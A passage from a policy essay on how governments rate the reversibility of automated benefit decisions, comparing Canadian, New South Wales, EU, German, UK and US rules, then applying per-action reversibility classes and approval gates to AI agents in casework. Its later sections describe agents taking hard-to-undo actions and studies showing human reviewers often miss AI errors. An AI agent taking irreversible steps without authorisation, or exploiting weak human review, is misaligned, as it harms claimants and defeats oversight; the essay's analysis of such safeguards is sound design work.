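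The guide does not specify whether the impact level depends on the current score or on the raw score before the deduction. An older version of the online tool, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, shows the two scores separately beside the level. The level probably depends on the current score, since otherwise the deduction would not affect what a department has to do. If it does depend on the current score, good answers on mitigation can remove the requirement for a human decision.

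Some mitigation measures, such as an audit trail or a good appeals process, make harm easier to undo, while others, such as removing names from data, protect people in different ways. The guide's descriptions of the mitigation areas do not mention continuing a payment during an appeal or checking how quickly a correction reaches people. A department could apparently receive the full deduction without doing either, and its software could then stop payments in cases that an official would otherwise have had to consider.

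### When a department does not know the answer

According to the instructions, officials who do not know the answer to a question should "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that isn't sure whether it will have an audit trail gets the least credit. But it has the opposite effect for risk questions, because a department that has never looked into what happens to wrongly refused applicants gets a lower risk score than one that has found that some of them lost their homes.

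Departments are particularly likely not to know how reversible a decision is. HMRC could not tell its auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment, even after it had restored thousands. Before launching a system, a department may have no idea how many people would miss rent or medical treatment because of an error.

The instruction is the same for the early and final assessments, but it is easier to defend at the start of the design phase, when officials don't yet know much about the system. If every unknown answer counted as the worst case, most early projects would look dangerous and the score would be of little use. That reasoning no longer applies when the department repeats the questionnaire before launch, because a department that still doesn't know whether people can recover from a wrong decision has not done the work needed to justify automating that decision.

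Expert reviewers can catch some of these gaps. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to first check the department's answers against the available information. If they find a discrepancy that could require a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. But Level I projects need no review. Suppose a project would score 46 points if officials knew all the answers, but scores 43 because they do not know how reversible the effects are. Its score falls from 27% to 25%, which moves it from Level II to Level I, so no reviewer has to look at the missing answer.

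### Reversing the decision or its effects

The official guide sometimes refers to the reversibility of a decision and sometimes to the reversibility of its effects. The two were very different in Mrs Tate's case. An official could truthfully say that the decision was reversible because people can appeal and get their money back, but to judge whether its effects were reversible, the official would have to consider what happens to tenants while they wait for a tribunal.

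The 2023 directive refers to "impacts" when describing the levels, which is the better approach. An official filling in the questionnaire should therefore look beyond the right of appeal. The department can easily confirm that an appeal exists, but looking further requires information about rent arrears, health and family life that it may never have collected.

The descriptions also combine reversibility with duration. Level I effects are reversible and brief, and Level IV effects are irreversible and perpetual. Many harms don't pair the two this way, so they don't fit neatly into one of the four levels. The cut to Louella Jones's home care in Arkansas was temporary, but its effects were irreversible. A Robodebt debt could last for years, although the money itself was easy to return.

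A short irreversible harm is easier to underrate than a long reversible one, because a department can describe it as temporary. If the questions on reversibility and duration are worth similar amounts, a low score for duration would partly offset a high score for irreversibility, even though the harm still could not be undone.

### What departments have published

By August 2024, Canadian departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department, according to Kaye's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, an article for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. The assessments cover very different decisions. The transport department assessed a system that estimates the risk that incoming air cargo contains explosives, and the veterans' department assessed software to support decisions on disability benefits.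 The employment department assessed a machine-learning model that helps sort old benefit claims for recalculation, and the federal police assessed a tool that categorises images of child sexual exploitation.

The tool gives each project a single level, but the cargo system shows how hard it is to give a single answer on reversibility. If the system wrongly flags a parcel, someone inspects the parcel and it arrives late, but if it misses a bomb, people may die. The employment department's model is less dramatic, but it could leave someone at the back of the queue for money they are owed, and the effect would depend on how badly they needed it.

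The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a question about people whom a system had "wrongfully included or overlooked". Officials would answer with a single rating, from little impact to very high impact. They would have to consider both kinds of error, but a single rating can't show which is worse.

This is a particular problem for immigration tools. Suppose a tool can approve routine work permits by itself but leaves every refusal to an officer. If the department considers only what the tool may do alone, it can reasonably describe the effects on applicants as mild. But the tool also selects which applications an officer examines, and it may influence how the officer sees them. The directive covers this kind of sorting as well as final decisions, so the assessment should include the refusals. A wrongly refused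 applicant might lose a job offer or pass the age limit for a youth programme before a court hears the case.

Kaye reports that automated tools can influence whether immigrants may work and whether people have to live apart from their spouses or children. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, considers the assessments the main public source of information on these tools. One assessment covered a tool that sorts applications to work in Canada under an international youth scheme. The immigration department published it with an analysis of how the tool affected different groups, which Tao called "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". The analysis helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

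Information like this may protect people more than the score does. In Arkansas, lawyers had to go to trial to find out what was wrong with the software, whereas a Canadian lawyer who can read how a tool sorts applications already has a starting point for finding faults. An outsider can also question a department's claim that the effects of its decisions are reversible, if the department has explained that claim and not just ticked a box.

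### The argument for a combined score

Dawn Hall, who works on the questionnaire at the Secretariat, told Kaye that an important purpose of the scoring was to match the strictness of the rules to the risk. Counting more than reversibility makes sense because a system with poor data is more likely to make mistakes, and one that nobody can explain makes them harder to find. Departments also need an answer they can act on, and a fixed calculation treats projects more consistently than letting each department decide what counts as high risk.

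Adding the points together is a weakness. The expected harm from a system is its error rate multiplied by the damage each error does. When the points are added, good data can offset irreversible effects, even though it only makes errors rarer and does not reduce the harm to people who are still wrongly refused.

Kaye criticizes numerical ratings for a related reason. They can create new risks if people misread them, especially when departments assess themselves with poor guidance. Benoit Deshaies, who also oversees the questionnaire, accepted that the assessments varied in quality. In the early years IT departments often completed them, and he doubted that technical staff without legal or social expertise could properly judge effects on people's rights. He and Hall said the quality had improved as departments brought in a wider range of staff.

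The Secretariat's 2024 review proposed several checks on departments, including a signed summary from a senior official confirming that each system met the directive's requirements. Departments now have to approve updates to their assessments as well as review them, so at least one of the proposed changes took effect. The questionnaire also grew from 51 risk questions at the time of the review to 65 in May 2026. More questions can reveal more problems, but each addition makes reversibility a smaller part of the total unless the Secretariat adjusts the points.

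The review also found that the descriptions of the levels did not match what the questionnaire measured. It proposed adding the system's context and data to each description, while keeping "irreversible and perpetual" for Level IV. The new text would describe more accurately what the score contains, but a project with irreversible effects could still score at Level II.

Reporting the impact score separately would make such cases easier to spot. An early version of the questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, gave separate results for five criteria, including the impact on individuals and entities. Under the current system, the detailed results show the answers, but the single level determines the requirements.

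Another option is to keep the score and add a minimum level. If a wrong decision could do serious harm that nobody can undo, the project would be rated at least Level III, whatever it scored elsewhere. New South Wales and the European Union make more use of default rules for high-risk systems. A minimum level would give departments a stronger incentive to call doubtful effects reversible, so an outside reviewer would have to check that answer even for projects that scored at Level I. The rule would also need a threshold for seriousness, because almost any mistake wastes time that someone can't get back. Losing a home or going without medical care should trigger the minimum, but spending an evening looking for bank statements should not.

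## How New South Wales and the European Union treat irreversible harm

A minimum level for irreversible harm would build on an idea already in human rights guidance. The 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights tell companies to judge the severity of a harm by its scale, scope and "irremediable character". Scale means how grave the harm is, and scope means how many people it affects. A harm is irremediable to the extent that those people cannot be returned to their previous position. A harm to a few people can therefore count as severe because it cannot be repaired.

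Under the UN principles, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The UN wrote the principles for businesses, but a public body could use the same order. Suppose a council finds that its program wrongly stopped 500 housing benefit awards, and its staff can reopen 50 a day. They would start with tenants whose landlords had given notice, because a payment tomorrow might save a home that a payment in two weeks would not. Working in date order would be simple and look fair, but it might reach some of these tenants too late.

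UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, applied a similar idea to AI in a recommendation that its member states adopted in 2021. Under the recommendation, which isn't binding, "final human determination should apply" when people understand a decision's effects to be irreversible or difficult to reverse. Because this depends on what people understand, a department that has never looked into the effects of its mistakes can satisfy it more easily, as with the Canadian questionnaire. It is also unclear how much a person must do to "determine" a case. In the travel-data scheme, HMRC staff formally suspended every payment but had little to decide.

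### The 2022 rules in New South Wales

From March 2022, New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, required its agencies to assess their AI projects. According to iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*, the state announced the rules weeks after its ombudsman revealed that Revenue NSW, which collects state taxes and fines, had unlawfully used an automated system to recover debts between 2016 and 2019. Nobody oversaw the system, and it emptied some vulnerable people's bank accounts.

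Gilbert + Tobin's *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework* (2022) explains that, under the 2022 rules, agencies assessed their own projects, including whether the system could cause reversible or irreversible harm. The NSW Ombudsman's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Assessment Tool*, adapted for the ombudsman's own staff, shows how the grading worked, with separate questions on significant or irreversible harm, reversible harm, and secondary or cumulative harm.

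The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation reproduces the state's definitions, under which secondary harm includes later harm that follows from an initial one and harm to someone who had no dealings with the system. Mrs Tate's eviction is an example of the first kind, and her grandson's lost schooling is an example of the second. Asking about these harms separately makes officials look beyond the stopped payment.

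The definition of reversible harm is weaker because it covers any harm that someone can reverse "with some level of effort, cost and time" and sets no limit on any of the three. The Robodebt debts would count as reversible, even though claimants have waited years for compensation.

Grading harm as reversible or irreversible also makes less difference than one would expect from the labels. Under the ombudsman's tool, staff who expect either kind of harm need approval from the legal and risk branch and must consult senior executives. If a risk of irreversible harm remains, they must run a pilot and then formally review the benefits before expanding. If the remaining risk is of reversible harm, they need only the pilot, and only when that risk is mid-range or higher. A pilot limits how many people a system can harm, but not how severely. A person who loses home care by mistake during a pilot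 misses as many meals as one who loses it after a full rollout.

Officials answered all these questions with planned mitigations in mind, so an optimistic plan could make a serious risk look small and affect whether the project got outside review. Under the 2022 rules, a project went to a review body if its risk after mitigation was mid-range or higher, if it cost more than A$5 million, or if a particular state digital fund was paying for it. In a version described in Australian Government Architecture's *NSW artificial intelligence assessment framework*, agencies considered referral if the risk was still high after all mitigations.

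### Separating the harm from the safeguards

The state has since redesigned the framework. Daniel Ward, an adviser in its Office for AI, told Digital NSW, the state's digital agency, that the old assessment could take more than 40 hours and relied on agencies to judge their own risk. Officials now answer 16 questions, which takes about 15 minutes, and built-in rules calculate a risk rating before mitigations are taken into account. Agencies with higher-risk systems then answer more detailed questions.

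The main conceptual change in the redesign is that it separates intrinsic risk from design risk. *Building Trust in Government AI*, by CSIRO, the national science agency that helped with the redesign, defines intrinsic risks as those that exist whether AI, ordinary software or a person does the task. They depend on the purpose of the task, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether the harm could be irreversible. A system that could cause irreversible harm is high-risk by default. Design risks come from choices about the system, such as how much it does without a person and whether people can get mistakes corrected.

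In Arkansas, for example, the missed meals would be an intrinsic risk, because a disabled person would miss them whether a nurse or an algorithm wrongly cut the hours. The computer's default of ending care unless staff intervened would be a design risk, which the state could have removed. Separating the two lets people who know the service decide whether to use AI for the task, while technical staff work on making the system safer. The separation also avoids the main weakness of the Canadian score, in which good data can offset irreversible effects.

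But the line between the two isn't always clear, because whether harm is irreversible depends partly on redress. An official could call Mrs Tate's stopped payment reversible or irreversible, depending on how quick they assumed an appeal would be. The safest approach is to answer the question about irreversibility as if nobody will correct the mistake for several months, and to assume redress will be quick only after testing it.

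The framework combines the answers in four layers:

1. **Intrinsic risk.** Systems that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or cause irreversible harm, are high-risk by default.
2. **Pattern matching.** Rules look for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data in a system that offers no redress.
3. **Safety net.** Further checks look for high risks that the first two layers may have missed, and for new dangerous combinations.
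4. **Score.** The tool adds up the risks and compares the total with the earlier results. A mismatch suggests an unusual case that needs a closer look.

If the council's officials put its wage-matching program through these layers and recognise that a tenant could be evicted, the first layer would rate the program high. If they say instead that any mistake is easy to reverse, the second layer might still flag the combination of vulnerable people, a decision without human involvement and slow redress.

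CSIRO says that if one method misses a risk, another will probably detect it. That is plausible when the rules are wrong, since a badly set scoring threshold would not affect the first layer. It is less convincing when officials' answers are wrong, because all four layers use the same answers. Officials who underestimate the harm from a stopped payment may also underestimate how vulnerable the claimants are and overestimate how well the appeals process works.

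### The test on 2,400 use cases

CSIRO reports that testers tried the redesigned logic on more than 2,400 AI use cases. Twenty were reference cases for which the testers already expected a particular risk level, drawn from real uses in New South Wales, examples in the EU AI Act and databases of AI incidents. CSIRO says the framework consistently identified the high-risk cases and matched the expected results.

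The test can measure accuracy only on the twenty reference cases, where the right answer is known, so the large number of cases is less informative than it looks. Even if the framework rated all twenty correctly and they were a random sample, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). But they were not a random sample. They came from legislation and well-known incidents, and such examples are likely to be clearer than a typical project, so a framework could rate them all correctly and still misrate an obscure data match in a housing department. The other cases could usefully reveal odd or inconsistent results, but not how often the rating was right.

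A test of the logic could not show whether officials answer the questions accurately. CSIRO also ran usability tests with agency staff and found that the new structure was clearer and less tiring. To check accuracy, the state could ask several officials to assess the same system independently and compare their answers on irreversibility. It could also review systems that have run for a year to see whether people suffered harm that officials had rated as reversible. HMRC's travel matching, which officials had expected to do little harm, would have been a good candidate for such a review.

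### What a high rating requires

A high risk rating leads to more checks. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services, which would be high-risk because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people get. The agency would have to complete a privacy assessment, obtain legal and cybersecurity reviews and meet accessibility requirements. According to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, the agency cannot choose which checks to do. It must also enter the system in its AI register and repeat the assessment whenever the system's features, data, purpose or decisions change.

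The agency must then refer the system to a committee of independent experts and public servants, chaired by Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner. But the committee only gives advice, and agencies keep "full decision-making authority and accountability", according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. So although New South Wales recognises irreversible harm, a high rating there, unlike a Level III rating in Canada, does not by itself stop software from making the final decision.

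Leaving the decision with the agency is defensible, because an agency that needed a committee's permission might blame the committee when something went wrong. The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) also do this, on the basis that an impact assessment produces a report, not a licence. The rules still make it illegal to use certain systems without an assessment, and they add an expert board and public participation for high-risk ones. Public participation matters because an agency finds it harder to ignore advice that outsiders have seen.

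The high category is also very broad. It includes both a chatbot that gives someone the wrong form and software that could cut a disabled person's care. If the committee spends its time on chatbots, it will have less time for systems whose mistakes nobody can repair.

### Article 7 of the EU AI Act

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists uses that count as high-risk. *Article 7* governs how the European Commission may change the list. To add a use, the Commission must find that it falls within one of the listed areas, such as education or public services, and is at least as risky as the uses already there.

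The Commission must consider eleven criteria when it compares the risks. Criterion (i) is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available. But outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible", so a company cannot argue that such an outcome is harmless because an official can easily cancel it.

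Suppose the current list doesn't cover software that selects benefit claimants for fraud checks, and the Commission wants to add it. A supplier argues that a check is easy to cancel and doesn't by itself stop payments. If the software had unlawfully selected people by nationality, as the Dutch risk model did, the Commission would have to treat that outcome as hard to reverse even if officials later dropped every check.

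Criterion (k) is just as relevant to reversibility. The Commission must consider whether EU law already offers effective redress, but it may not count claims for damages, so the possibility of suing for money afterwards doesn't make a use look safer. This is stricter than the US Supreme Court's view of back pay in *Mathews*.

Read literally, criterion (i) is very broad. Paying someone's disability benefit a day late may affect a fundamental right and so count as irreversible, even though the agency can easily correct it. This breadth matters little in Article 7, because reversibility is only one criterion and the Commission must also weigh the benefits of the use. The same wording would be too broad as a rule for agencies, because almost any wrong benefit decision would count as irreversible and they could not tell which cases needed the most care.

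The clause applies to the Commission when it adds or modifies a use on the list, and the same criteria apply when it removes one. It does not require a housing agency to check whether its own decisions are reversible, and it gives an evicted tenant no right to have anything restored. Listing a use also does not forbid software from making the decision alone.

### Duties for public-benefit systems

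The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems already includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and make it possible for a person to override the results. Agencies that use them must monitor how they work and assign trained people with the authority to intervene.

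A public body must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. It has to identify who could be harmed and how, and describe what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. This is the nearest EU equivalent to a reversibility assessment. The body could still write a plausible plan for complaints without finding out how long it takes to restore a payment after someone complains.

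The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also lets agencies reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments and requires the EU's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire. This could save a lot of duplicated work, but a data protection assessment may contain nothing about evictions or missed care. Whether agencies consider these harms will depend largely on whether the template includes a question about them.

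The Act's duties may not apply to simple software at all. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude those that only carry out rules written by people. The Dutch machine-learning model is the kind of system the Act is meant to cover. Robodebt's averaging and the Arkansas flowchart probably would not be covered, although they caused some of the worst harm.

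### Germany: whether the official has discretion

Other governments limit automation for reasons that have little to do with reversibility. In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, according to Lexmea's text of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. Ludwigs and Velling note in a study of German public law that the rule took effect on 1 January 2017.

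The best reason not to automate discretionary decisions is that lawmakers give officials discretion when they cannot list every relevant circumstance in advance. An official deciding whether to close a restaurant over a hygiene breach can consider how serious it was and whether the owner has fixed it. A program that closes every restaurant with the same breach does not use that discretion. Requiring a legal basis for automation is also valuable, because under a similar rule Australian officials would have had to find a law permitting automated debts before Robodebt began.

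The rule works badly when the law leaves the authority no choice but the facts are wrong. Suppose a statute requires the authority to withdraw a taxi driver's licence once he has a certain number of penalty points, and another provision lets software issue the withdrawal. If the database records someone else's points against him, he could lose his job and his regular customers before anyone corrects it. Section 35a would allow the automated withdrawal because the authority had no discretion. Yet it would prevent software from waiving a €10 late fee if the waiver was discretionary, though the authority could easily collect the money later.

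An objection might suspend the withdrawal, unless another statute removed that protection. But the driver may not get a chance to point out the mistake beforehand. Ludwigs and Velling explain that German law has long allowed exceptions to the duties to hear people and give reasons when authorities use automated help to issue decisions. Social benefits have a separate procedural code with a looser test, under which software may decide alone if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. That test could protect claimants well if the software can detect unusual cases, but the program that matched Mrs Tate to a stranger did not detect anything unusual about her.

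### The United Kingdom: safeguards after the decision

The British approach relies on people challenging decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and involve no meaningful human participation. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

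Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". For sensitive data, such as health information, a tighter rule remains. Software may use such data to decide alone only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision meets conditions about legal authority or a contract. So a decision to raise someone's disability payment by £5 a week may face a stricter rule than a decision to stop Mrs Tate's rent.

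The argument for applying safeguards after a decision is that most automated decisions are routine and many are favourable. When software approves an application in seconds, the claimant has no reason to want an official to check it first. Agencies can then use their staff for disputed cases, where the claimant often knows exactly what is wrong.

The law handles Mrs Tate's case badly. She could demand that an officer look at her file, but the four safeguards don't require the council to keep paying her in the meantime, and the section sets no deadline for the officer. Ministers can make regulations about when organisations must provide the safeguards, and these could set a deadline. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* warned that the change would remove the existing right for most decisions and might miss the chance to improve the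 safeguards.

She might not get those safeguards. The ICO, the data protection regulator, has published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, systems that simply apply a rule set by a person would fall outside the provisions. If the final guidance keeps this approach, the council could argue that its program only applied the income limit. It would be harder to argue that the program was only applying a rule when it matched her to a stranger's wages.

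A public body can also avoid the provisions by involving an official, but it's uncertain how much that person must do. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently. If an officer spends ten seconds approving each suspension, claimants may lose the statutory safeguards without getting a proper decision from a person.

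### The United States: whether the effect is significant

US federal agencies follow a memorandum on AI, M-25-21, that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. They must test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. People affected should also have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

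This approach is strong because it is based on how a decision affects people and covers software that only advises an official. A federal agency cannot avoid the safeguards by having someone sign each recommendation if the recommendation is still a principal basis for the decision. The approach also requires testing in advance, which could reveal a fault as common as Michigan's before it hurt anyone.

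But a loss can be significant whether or not the agency can repay it. An AI system that delays a business loan and one that ends a veteran's home care could both count as high-impact and face the same minimum safeguards, with no general rule that the care must continue during an appeal. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, while Arkansas, Michigan and Tennessee ran their own systems. The cut to Louella Jones's home care was significant, but a state agency made it using fixed rules. Even if the memorandum had existed in 2016, it would not have required Arkansas to test the algorithm before using it.

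## Reversibility classes for AI agents, applied to casework

Canada and New South Wales give each system a single risk rating, but an AI agent is hard to rate this way. An agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. In a benefit case, it might read the file, edit an address, send a letter and stop a payment. Some of those steps are much easier to undo than others.

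When software only recommends, a bad recommendation does no harm unless an official follows it. An agent's mistake can take effect immediately, and the agent can base its next steps on the error. Suppose an agent finds an old letter in Mrs Tate's file and changes her address back to her previous flat. It then stops her payment and posts the notice to that flat. A clerk could correct the address in a minute, but by the time anyone notices, Mrs Tate may have lost weeks of her time to appeal.

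### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose rating each action separately. They define five classes and suggest what an agent may do by default in each:

| Class | Can someone undo the action? | Default rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | There is nothing to undo | Act alone |
| R1: restorable | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2: compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask first, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
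| R3: hard to recover | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | No, and nobody can compensate for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Exact restoration has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change. A council that logs every old address meets the first requirement but fails the second if the agent's team has to ask another department to change an address back.

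An action's most serious effect determines its class, so the same tool can fall into different classes depending on how the agent uses it. An action that nobody has classified counts as R4, unless a trusted supplier's description of the tool supports a lower class. Under this default, an agent connected to a new payment system would keep stopping for permission until someone had worked out what each command did. This is inconvenient, but it makes the agency that wants to automate responsible for classifying the commands.

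### How well the ratings hold up

Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools for agents, including tools for files, databases, web browsers and payments. They rated 333 of them R0, meaning they change nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. These figures don't measure how often agents use each tool.

Sufi then reviewed a selection of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, six were lower, and 67 were higher, meaning that the action looked harder to undo than the registry indicated. Disagreement was greatest for tools labelled restorable in the registry. Sufi confirmed that label for only one of the 31, although it allows an agent to change something without asking.

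Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this does not measure accuracy. Sufi is a co-author, not an independent judge, and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. At least one proposal wrongly treated a browser tool that could write a file as having no effect. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. Two benefit offices could easily disagree in the same way, so they would need worked examples from their own systems.

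Suppliers' own labels would not solve this, because they can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but have no category for an action that someone can compensate for. That would be a serious gap in benefits work, where the usual remedy for a wrongly stopped payment is to pay the arrears.

### When undoing one change destroys another

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing an action works in practice. In one experiment, a tool edited a text file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed the tool's edit, but it also erased the other writer's work in all four test files. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the tool's edit, so it kept the later work but left the tool's edit in place. A third method merged the versions, which removed the tool's edit and kept the later work, but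 it left the file unchanged when both changes were on the same line.

A database test had a similar result. A tool created a table, and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the new row. A check that only compared the database before the table's creation and after its deletion would have reported a perfect recovery.

The same could happen to a benefit file. An agent enters the wrong wages on Monday, and on Tuesday a clerk records that the claimant's landlord has given notice. If the council restores Sunday's copy on Wednesday, it loses the landlord's notice along with the wages. It would do better to reverse only the wages entry, after checking that nobody has changed that entry in the meantime. This approach worked in the database tests. (Copies of the wages entry held by other agencies would still need their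 own corrections.)

Waghmare and Sufi chose their tests to probe particular claims about recovery and ran them on invented files on local machines, so the results don't show how often recovery works in general. The later edits were made one at a time, so the tests don't show what happens when two people change a record at the same moment. Their software can require confirmation that a backup exists, but it does not make the backup or check that it is complete. They also say they have not shown that the classes reduce harm in real use.

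### Six steps in a benefit case

Waghmare and Sufi did not rate benefit systems, but their definitions suggest classes for six common steps:

| Action | Likely class | What could make the harm worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | R0 | The agent passes the contents to someone outside the agency |
| Drafting a letter | R1 | The agency sends it |
| Editing an address | R1 | A notice goes to the wrong address, or another agency copies it |
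| Sending a denial | R4 | The person believes it and gives up |
| Suspending a payment | R1 until the next payment is due, then R2 or higher | The person misses rent, meals or medicine |
| Passing a debt to collectors | R4 | The collector adds charges or contacts the person's family |

Suspending a payment shows most clearly how a technically reversible action can have irreversible effects. After the program ended Mrs Tate's award on 4 May, a clerk could have restored it with the same command in May, July or November. Restoring it on 5 May would have left her exactly where she had been. In early July, the council could have paid her £1,800 in arrears, which would have been a good equivalent (R2). After the bailiffs evicted her in November, nothing the council did could return the flat (R4).

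R2 also depends on who decides that the substitute is acceptable. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the principal decides. This is the person or body whose authority the agent uses, which in casework would normally be the agency. The council may consider £5,400 a fair substitute for six months of missing benefit, but Mrs Tate would not accept it as compensation for losing her home. An agency that adopts these classes should judge the substitute from the claimant's position, or it could label nearly every stopped payment compensable.

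For letters, the classes are stricter than an agency would need. Waghmare and Sufi rate any deliberate message to an outsider R4, since deleting the stored copy does not make the recipient forget it. An appointment reminder is therefore R4, and so is a denial, even though an official can legally cancel the denial the next day. Waghmare and Sufi do not intend the classes to replace an assessment of how severe the harm is. An agency would still need that assessment here, because only the denial could leave someone without food.

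Their treatment of incidental messages causes a further problem. When a change to a record automatically triggers a notification, they classify the action by whether someone can restore the record. Many changes to a benefit award trigger a letter, so an agency could put the same suspension in R2 or R4 depending on whether it counted the letter as part of the action. They admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

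### Four kinds of gate

An agency can apply one of four gates to each action.

In the **act alone** class, the agent proceeds on its own and leaves a record. This suits reading a file or drafting a letter, provided the agent cannot send the contents anywhere.

**Act after a delay.** The agent proposes a change, the agency tells the people who could spot a mistake, and the change takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes write staging, in which the agent edits a draft record and the official one stays the same until someone confirms the change. An agency could combine a draft record with a deadline. For an address change, it could send letters to both the old and new addresses and wait two weeks. HMRC similarly now allows a month for replies before it suspends child benefit. But a delay doesn't help if nobody hears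 about it, as happened with Michigan's online questionnaires.

**Act after approval.** A person has to agree before the agent continues. The agency can require this at a fixed step in every case, or let the agent decide when to ask. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. At first an expert checked every item. As accuracy improved, the body switched to sending an expert only the items about which the software has low confidence. That is reasonable for internal mail, because a department that gets the wrong document can pass it on. It would have been risky in Mrs Tate's case, because a program that matched both her name and her date of birth might have had high confidence in the match. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach a reviewer as well as on the reviewer's competence.

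**Never act.** The agency doesn't give the agent the means to take these actions. Safin and Balta recommend building such limits into the tool, so that it rejects any forbidden request from the model. A payment tool could let an agent restart a benefit but refuse any command to reduce one. This class is stricter than Waghmare and Sufi's rule for R4, which still lets an agent act once someone has authorised it. Passing a debt to collectors is a good candidate for this class, because an agency loses little if an official does it instead.

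None of these gates makes an action easier or harder to undo once it has happened. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action and approval as a choice about the process. Mrs Tate's eviction would have been just as permanent if the council's chief executive had personally signed the order stopping her benefit. Conversely, an agent that waived a £10 fee without legal authority would have acted improperly, even though the council could easily collect the money later.

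### Whether people catch the mistakes

An approval gate protects claimants only if the people approving reject wrong actions. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance rules. A control group answered without help and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot suggestion with each question, and the researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

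Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored 27 percentage points higher than the control group. But on questions where the researchers could compare results with and without a wrong suggestion, the wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 points, from 38%. The drop was largest on easy questions, where caseworkers got 75% right without a chatbot but only about 30% with a wrong suggestion.

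So an agency can't use its staff's normal accuracy to predict how many errors they will catch. If approvers behaved like these caseworkers, they would correct about 30 of every 100 wrong answers to easy questions, even though they could have answered 75 correctly on their own. The estimate for easy questions is imprecise because it is based on only four. The participants were not government officials and couldn't look up the rules. But they were experienced, and their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

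People may be especially slow to correct software that is too harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. The experts were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as coming from AI. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. If officials react the same way, requiring their approval will be least effective at catching wrongful denials, the errors that hurt claimants most.

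Checking an agent is harder than checking one answer, because the mistake may lie in an early step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies in which people who read through an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that listed the agent's assumptions made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

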